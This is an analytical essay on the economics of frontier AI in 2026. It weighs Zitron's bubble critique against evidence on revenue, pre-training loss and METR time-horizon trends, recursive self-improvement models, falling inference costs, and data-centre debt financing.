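The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (April 2026) is probably the best reply to Zitron. It points out that he has repeatedly announced the end of the boom since March 2024, and wrote that summer that generative AI was at or past its peak. Since then, AI as good as GPT-4 has become about a thousand times cheaper, and about 30% of the 500 largest American companies have signed contracts with a leading AI start-up.

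By 2026 Zitron was also suggesting that the developers' revenue figures were false. He questioned how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December to over $2.3 billion in April. Anthropic's filings have since shown revenue averaging about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter.

The filings do support him on past losses. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in nearly $4.6 billion, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. But $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in Anthropic's filing was an accounting charge, as Dina (2026) explains in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Anthropic's operating losses over the first three quarters of 2026 were only about $1.3 billion. OpenAI's finances are much worse, with 2025 operating expenses of $34 billion on revenue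 of $13 billion, according to Zitron.

The Argument also finds a tension in Zitron's case. He says that companies are building too many data centres, and that many of them aren't getting built. Delays would reduce a glut, but a company that had already borrowed to buy chips would still pay interest while they aged in a warehouse. Zitron estimates that buyers have yet to install $200 billion to $300 billion of Nvidia's chips.

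The Argument concedes that the build-out may be too large. American software engineers and testers earn about $250 billion a year in total, and The Argument doubts that coding alone could justify the planned data centres if AI stopped improving. So the reply to Zitron's financial argument depends partly on Ord being wrong about the technology, or at least too early.

### The bills due in 2027

Zitron's most testable claim is that the trouble will start in 2027. Much of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to isn't ready yet, so they haven't started paying for it. He compares this to American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, which often had a low interest rate for the first two years. When the rate went up, typically from 7% to 9.5% in early 2007, monthly payments rose by 25 to 30%. Many borrowers had counted on refinancing before then.

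Zitron puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined commitments at $1.3 trillion. About $517 billion of this is Anthropic's, which matches the $518 billion in its September prospectus. Anthropic's commitments had risen to about $900 billion by November. The other $750 billion of Zitron's total is what OpenAI expected to spend on compute through 2030, and Zitron doesn't show that OpenAI has signed contracts for all of it.

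He expects at least $200 billion to fall due in 2027. He uses bank estimates that Anthropic will pay Google and Amazon about $127 billion that year, and his figures for OpenAI add up to about $102 billion. The payment schedule in Anthropic's filing implies only about $80 billion for all its suppliers, though the company may well buy more than it has committed to.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute bill is a little over $180 billion, based on the filing for Anthropic and Zitron's figures for OpenAI. In autumn 2026 the two companies were together taking in about $118 billion a year, so their revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover compute alone. Their combined annualised revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, and homeowners in 2007 could not hope for their incomes to grow like that. But OpenAI's share of the bill is about twice its annualised revenue, which had stalled by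 November.

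## Whether AI progress is accelerating

OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to be able to pay their 2027 bills if their models are improving faster and faster, since better models may attract more paying customers. Double exponential improvement would curve upwards even on a logarithmic chart, and the doubling time might fall from eight months one year to four the next and two the year after.

If the doubling time falls from eight months to four and then stays at four, progress has sped up once and then continued exponentially at the faster rate. After two years, this looks the same as the start of a double exponential. Evidence for double exponential growth therefore has to cover at least three separate periods, each faster than the one before by a similar factor.

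### OpenAI's loss record

The most dramatic sign of acceleration comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pre-training loss of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods rely on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI.

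Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

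Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% after it. Under a scaling law, each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last, so with steady growth in compute, loss should have fallen more slowly over time.

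Loss is a logarithm, so a straight line on this chart means exponential progress, and two straight lines mean a single speed-up. The new trend has lasted less than a year. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The ratio is so high partly because the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as the earlier GPT-4.5, so some of the recent improvement only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

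gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. If gw is right, the average over the whole record is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. On METR's two lines, that average is roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before 2026.

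The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

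Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which makes the same point about reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before.

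### Capability and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 tests into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration in one, an index built from machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training models for such conditions. The speed-up may therefore be largest on work that developers train models to do.

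Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor a similar index from METR shows a break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. If so, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly through better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more through better prediction in 2026, without any change in the overall pace.

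The blogger nostalgebraist divides the record by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and then overtook OpenAI's. Each company's line is roughly straight before and after its speed-up. The industry is not moving four times as fast as at the start, as it would be if the whole industry had sped up both times.

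METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, lists METR's figures as of February 2026 and adds its own estimate for the previous six months.

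| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| All models to February 2026 | 183 days | 4 times |
| Models from 2023 to February 2026 | 123 days | 8 times |
| Models from 2024 and 2025 | About 3.5 months | About 10 times |
| Six months to February 2026 (newsletter's estimate) | 46 days | About 260 times |

The doubling times get shorter down the table, but this doesn't establish double exponential growth, because the periods overlap. If the doubling time had dropped once around the start of 2024 and stayed constant since, averages that left out more of the early years would still be shorter. Only the last row suggests a further speed-up, and six months is too short to establish a trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November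 2026 update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time would be skewed if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

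Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. This could explain some of the rapid growth at short horizons, but not the growth beyond GPT-5.2, which already had a horizon of over six hours. METR also finds long horizons difficult to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

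### When research speeds itself up

One speed-up could lead to another if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback has to be. They use A for algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers need only a third of the compute to train an equally capable model. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress speeds itself up if

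a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A directly raises the speed of discovery. It is below one if ideas get harder to find, as they have in industries from farming to semiconductors. The other two terms describe the feedback through AI itself. A 1% rise in A raises AI's capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the speed of discovery by b%.

If the total is below one, growth slows unless developers keep adding people and compute. If it is exactly one, as in Kurzweil's model with constant spending, growth is exponential. If it is constant and above one, growth is hyperbolic. Growth is double exponential only if the total stays above one but falls towards it as 1 + 1/ln A, and there is no obvious reason for AI research to follow that path.

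To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × c > 1

They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take c to be about 6.5 with capability measured on Epoch AI's index. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that each point has raised effort by only about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure is rising.

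With 9%, the product is about 0.6. A loop of that strength still speeds up progress. Each improvement leads to a further one 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. If the loop gets no stronger, and people and compute keep growing steadily, progress speeds up and then settles at a new constant rate. AI systems that are useful researchers, but not yet good enough to set off a self-sustaining acceleration, might therefore produce a single speed-up of about twofold.

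The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering all stages of training, that puts the improvement at tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

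### The loop through revenue

Better AI also brings in money that can buy more compute. With v for the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more capable AI, the full condition is

b × c / (1 − a) + v × (t + d) + v × c × (x + i) / (1 − a) > 1

The other letters are also elasticities. The letters t and d measure how strongly capability responds to training compute and to data, while x and i measure how strongly the speed of discovery responds to compute for experiments and to compute for running AI researchers. The formula assumes that a is below one and that new compute and data grow in proportion to the revenue that buys them.

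The investment case depends on v × t, the elasticity of revenue to training compute. If this elasticity is one, revenue and compute grow exponentially, and if it is above one, their growth can accelerate even if AI systems do no research. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 gave an elasticity of about 1.02 for all its compute, but better algorithms contributed to that revenue, so the effect of compute alone was probably smaller. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers fund most of their spending with investors' money, so the loop between revenue and compute currently depends more on what investors expect than on what customers pay.

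### How good AI is at research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether the research loop has started. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

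nostalgebraist suspects that this is the same speed-up that OpenAI got from reinforcement learning in 2024, arriving a year later at Anthropic. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier one, since they weren't good enough then. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic should now continue at its new rate until someone finds another method of similar importance. If METR is right, the rate could keep rising as the models improve. Capability scores will be slow to settle the matter, because, as METR (2026) notes, they show an acceleration only after a developer has built the better model.

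Direct tests of research ability are quicker. Developers' own results, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, are mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

METR tested models on a speedrun, a contest to make a training program faster. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the ideas usable in principle, but called most of them parameter tweaking. In METR's November update, models also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

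These results suggest that AI is better at tuning a well-defined system than at devising a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues show why that would produce a temporary speedup instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%, but even eliminating it would only halve the total. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't improve.

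Data could be a bottleneck of this kind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If AI improved only the models and methods, it would speed up the smaller source of progress, at least at that scale, though AI might also learn to produce better data.

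A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If better ideas still take as many experiments to test, AI researchers can't speed up progress much unless developers also buy more compute.

### Faster models and faster revenue

Even if AI research is accelerating, the gains might not reach customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. Models could improve quickly at optimising code, where a computer can check the answer, but more slowly at work that depends on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment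 over the past three years.

So far, revenue and capability have sped up at different times. If the time horizon has doubled every four months since the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose by about 44% per doubling in 2024, about 60% in 2025, and roughly 90% or more in the first seven or eight months of 2026. Revenue growth therefore accelerated while the time horizon grew at a constant rate, perhaps because the models had become reliable enough for more jobs, or because more customers were starting to use what the models could already do.

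*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, attributed the faster revenue growth to Anthropic and warned that this growth might slow once Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn even though its base models were improving at the fastest rate in METR's analysis.

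## Whether the cost of AI work keeps falling

Better models bring in more revenue only if customers can afford to run them. Claims that AI is getting cheaper and that its costs are soaring can both be right, because they refer to different costs. The price of doing what last year's best model could do has fallen sharply, but a company that always gives the newest model the longest job it can handle may still see its bill go up. The price of the chips that run both models depends on supply as well as on progress in AI.

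### What last year's abilities cost now

Epoch AI's latest estimate is for a fixed level of capability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, took scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. They count the cost of answering a question, so a model that needs fewer tokens counts as cheaper even if each token costs the same. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. Over four quarters this compounds to

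(1 / 0.53)^4 ≈ 12.7

or roughly 13-fold a year. The direct measurements begin in 2023, according to the full report, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, though coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021.

Roodman and Bye's main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. They calculate that the cost fell by a factor of 725.

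That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than their average. They find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later, possibly because a developer can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers. At 66% a quarter, the price falls 88% in six months, so the premium doesn't last long compared with a five-year loan.

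Altman's claim in early 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year therefore looks roughly right, or even slightly cautious. But the rate varies a lot with the test. Roodman and Bye find a fall of 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In Epoch AI's earlier study of six benchmarks, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

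Investors subsidising users probably explains some of the fall in prices, but not much. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised this question. OpenAI's operating expenses in 2025 were about 2.6 times its revenue, so it could have covered them all by charging about 2.6 times as much, if it lost no customers. Prices that fall 13-fold a year fall 169-fold in two years, and subsidies could explain that only if they kept growing at an enormous rate.

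Another reader, Mira, pointed out that a business using AI for real work also pays for retries, checks and a person to approve the result. Mira expects the total to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark answer. In the 100-step job, for example, each attempt costs $5 for the model and $40 for someone to check it. If the model's price falls to a thirteenth, the cost of an attempt only falls from $45 to about $40.40.

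### Why list prices fall more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices. It combines test results into a single capability scale and estimates how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. This is a factor of 1.7, compared with Epoch AI's 13.

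Much of the gap probably comes from what each study measures. Zhu's index covers models across the market, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu also uses the price per token, which misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task as well, but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

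Customers also tend to use the models that offer the best value. For 56 models with OpenRouter usage records in 2025, Zhu's method gives a sevenfold yearly fall if every model counts equally and more than 20-fold if models are weighted by tokens used. The margins of error are wide, but the typical token buyer seems to have done better than average list prices imply.

The average list price rose by about 7% a year, and the quality-adjusted price fell only because better models were released at similar prices. This is fairly good news for developers, since a customer who moves to each new model may keep paying about as much per token.

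Prices also fell unevenly. Half of the drop came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. They seem to have dropped again in August, but Zhu collected that month's prices differently.

Both studies depend on tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. If a cheap new model has memorised part of a test, its score overstates how much of an older model's work it can take over. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check behaved differently for newer models, which is consistent with those models having seen the questions. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the index it reduced the yearly price fall from 59% to 32%.

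### What the longest jobs cost

Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares AI prices to car prices: last year's model gets cheaper, but the new one stays expensive. Similarly, an earlier version of *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell considerably.

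This raises a doubt about METR's time horizons. If the newest models complete longer tasks only because testers spend far more on each one, customers may not be able to afford to use them for those tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to settle this by working out an hourly cost for each model. He divides the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the time a person would need for it. If a task that takes a person two hours costs $20 in compute, the model costs $10 an hour, however long it takes to finish.

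Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as the budget per task increases. The horizon rises quickly at first and then levels off. Each model's hourly cost is therefore lowest at one point, its point of best value, and much higher close to its limit. These are some of his readings.

| Worker | Hourly cost |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4 at its best value | $0.40 |
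| Grok 4 where its progress levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its best value | $40 |
| o3 on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He concluded there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

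He acknowledged that this evidence was limited. The chart covered only a few models, and he compared hourly cost with task length, not release date. METR had also estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the price of o1, an older and expensive model, so o3 and GPT-5 may have been several times cheaper than estimated.

### The dispute over Ord's method

Spending per task can rise because models take on bigger jobs, or because they use more compute for each hour of human work they replace. Only the second would make AI less competitive with people. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the more optimistic view, and a comment on it links to a detailed 2026 analysis that uses METR's records of individual attempts.

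The analysis multiplies the tokens used in each attempt by their price, then divides by the cost of paying a person to do the task. For each model, it uses only successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. Current leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If a person costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 for each hour of human work.

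It also estimates how fast horizons would have grown if customers had refused to spend more than a set share of the human cost. A task length counts as affordable if the model has at least a 50% chance of finishing the task within that spending limit. For example, if a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 80% of those successes stay within the limit, the chance is 56%, so four hours is affordable. With limits from a quarter down to 1/32 of the human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. The strictest limit, $3.75 an hour when an engineer costs $120 an hour, ruled out some models but hardly changed the trend.

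The main objection to Ord's method is that it divides the cost of long tasks by the length of shorter ones. METR calculates a model's horizon from its results on tasks of many lengths, including some much longer than the horizon. A bigger budget lets the model finish more of those long tasks, which raises the calculated horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of 1.6 hours, but reaching that horizon takes a $40 budget, enough for a four-hour task. The four-hour task costs $10 an hour, but Ord's method divides $40 by 1.6 and gets $25 an hour.

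The error grows because the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks that affect the horizon, not just typical ones. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the analysis, Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

This objection seems right, and it undermines most of Ord's evidence for rising hourly costs. But the 3% figure understates what a customer pays, because it counts only successes. Customers also pay for failures, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures raises the costs for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose unfinished tasks were expensive, but changes them little for most other models.

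Failures matter even when compute is almost free. Suppose a person would charge $240 for a two-hour job, and a model attempts it for $7.20, or 3% of that. If the model fails half the time and the person then does the job, failures add an average of $120. Checking each attempt adds another $40, which brings the average cost to about $167, a saving of 30%. If failed attempts cost ten times as much as successful ones, the average rises to about $200. Without that added cost, making the model 13 times cheaper saves less than $7 more per job, while raising its success rate from 50% to 80% saves $72.

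If AI work costs a constant share of what a human would cost, longer jobs also cost more. At 3%, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an eight-hour task costs $28.80. If the longest job AI can manage gets eight times as long in a year, a developer can charge eight times as much for it and stay just as competitive with a human worker. Higher spending per task can therefore mean that customers are getting more work done.

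### What the chips cost

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026, and demand still exceeded supply. Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If the price of a given capability fell 13-fold a year over roughly the same period, this improvement accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 8.7 must come from other sources, such as smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, more efficient software or lower profit margins.

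A hardware shortage could slow the fall in AI prices without stopping it. If computing power became 30% more expensive over a year instead of a third cheaper, and everything else improved as before, the price of a given capability would still fall about 6.7-fold.

The same price rise would be much more serious for a company borrowing to buy chips. A $1 billion loan would buy 23% less computing power than a year earlier, and each unit of computing power would have to earn 30% more to cover the same loan payments. The rising price of old chips and Anthropic's costly short-term compute were signs of such scarcity in 2026.

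Scarcity also reduces how much computing a growing budget can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, Anthropic gets about six times as much computing each year and OpenAI about 4.5 times. If computing power becomes 30% more expensive instead, the same budgets buy about 3.1 and 2.3 times as much.

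### When lower prices bring in more money

Lower prices increase revenue only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If use rises tenfold while the price falls to a third, revenue rises 3.3-fold. If the price instead falls to a thirteenth, revenue falls 23%.

| Price falls to | Revenue if use rises fivefold | Tenfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 6.7 times |
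| One tenth | 0.5 times | 1 times | 2 times |
| One thirteenth | 0.4 times | 0.8 times | 1.5 times |

A lender also needs to know how much compute the extra use requires. Revenue per gigawatt is the price of a unit of work multiplied by the amount of work a gigawatt can do. If better models and software let a gigawatt do 13 times as much work, and customers want all of it, the price can fall to a thirteenth and a gigawatt will still bring in $10 billion a year. If a gigawatt can do only 10 times as much work but competition still cuts the price to a thirteenth, revenue falls to $7.7 billion.

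OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about 3.3-fold in 2025 and its compute about 3.2-fold, which is consistent with prices falling about as fast as efficiency improved. If everything it sold had become 13 times cheaper, customers would have had to use about 43 times as much, and each gigawatt would have had to do nearly 14 times as much work. But much of what OpenAI sold that year was new work, which it didn't have to sell at a thirteenth of the old price.

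More recent prices show stronger competition. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price of OpenAI's tokens had fallen 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's 22%. To keep the same revenue, OpenAI would have to sell 1.6 times as many tokens and Anthropic 1.3 times as many. Chinese developers were in a price war of their own, but only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. Most of the pressure on American prices therefore probably came from elsewhere.

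A price cut reduces profit by a larger percentage than revenue unless costs fall by at least the same percentage as the price. Suppose a developer charges $1.00 for work that costs 40 cents to serve, then cuts the price by 38% and its serving costs by 20%. Its gross profit per unit falls from 60 cents to 30, so it has to sell twice as many units to make the same gross profit. The effective price can also fall because customers switch to smaller models. These cost less to run, so the developer's margin may shrink less than in this example.

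OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier. If its prices were still falling over those months, customers were using more AI for roughly the same money. That would be a concern for lenders, because AI can become more useful without producing more income to repay their loans.

Developers can avoid losing revenue to falling prices by selling work that older models can't do. Suppose half of a company's $100 million of revenue comes from work whose price falls to one-thirteenth within a year. Even if customers use five times as much of it, revenue from that work would fall from $50 million to $19 million, and the rest of the business would have to grow by 62% to keep total revenue level. Anthropic has shown that customers will pay more for models they prefer. It charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026, according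 to Fortune, while its revenue grew much faster.

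## Whether data centres earn back their loans

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, of which $28 billion is for computing equipment and $13 billion is for buildings and power supply. At the density the paper assumes, the campus would hold about 5,850 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each, or roughly 421,000 chips.

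Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to pass $800 billion in 2026, when it would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. Building them, along with work on later projects, would take about 3.6% of US GDP a year. The railway boom of 1865 to 1890 took about 2.4%, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier draft from March.

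### Borrowing through other companies

Large cloud companies increasingly rent data centres that someone else owns. Much as in the deal for Anthropic's chips, a developer sets up a separate company that borrows to build one site and repays the debt from the cloud company's rent. Lenders accept the arrangement because the tenant has a strong credit rating. The cloud company gets its computing without raising most of the money, and its reported debt stays low.

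For its Hyperion project, Meta planned a campus of about two gigawatts at a cost of around $30 billion, then sold 80% of the equity. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that a $27 billion bond financed the project and that investors price the bond more like US government debt than like a bet on AI.

Separate companies can borrow a larger share of a project's cost than the cloud companies themselves would. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a forecast that debt will cover about 40% of the industry's investment. But the cloud companies pay for much of the equipment with their own money, so the debt is concentrated in buildings and power, where it often reaches 70 to 80% of the cost. If a building financed with 75% debt loses a quarter of its value, the owners' stake is gone and the lenders bear any further loss.

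Lenders have begun to finance chips in the same way. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this to aircraft leasing but thinks chips are weaker collateral, because they become obsolete sooner and their value depends on how future models work. An investor may also be less diversified than it thinks. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of an institution that owns shares in a cloud company, a stake in a data centre fund and private loans to firms that rent out chips. These appear under different headings in its accounts, but all depend on demand for AI and on a few tenants.

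### What a backstop is worth

Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip financing shows how much lenders charge for different amounts of protection. Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders, called tranches. The two senior tranches, of $6 billion and $24 billion, get their money back first if something goes wrong. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, has also promised to cover part of their loss if Anthropic stops paying. The larger senior tranche earns 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion junior tranche, which Broadcom's promise doesn't cover, earns 8.5%.

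If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. Suppose the senior lenders were still owed $24 billion and the racks sold for $14 billion. The senior lenders would get the $14 billion from the sale and the other $10 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $26 billion, the senior lenders would be repaid in full, the junior lenders would get the remaining $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. Broadcom's total exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

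The gap between the two rates is 2.75 percentage points. Epoch AI points out that this overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, since the senior lenders would charge less anyway because they are repaid first. The lower rate also reduces repayments only slightly. A $1 billion loan repaid over five years takes $254 million a year at 8.5% and $236 million at 5.75%, about 7% less. The promise probably helped Anthropic mainly by making so many lenders willing to take part at all. The company had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the expansion.

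Google provides a similar backstop for buildings. At Lake Mariner, a site in the same expansion, the developer TeraWulf has borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. A company called Fluidstack will rent the buildings for ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

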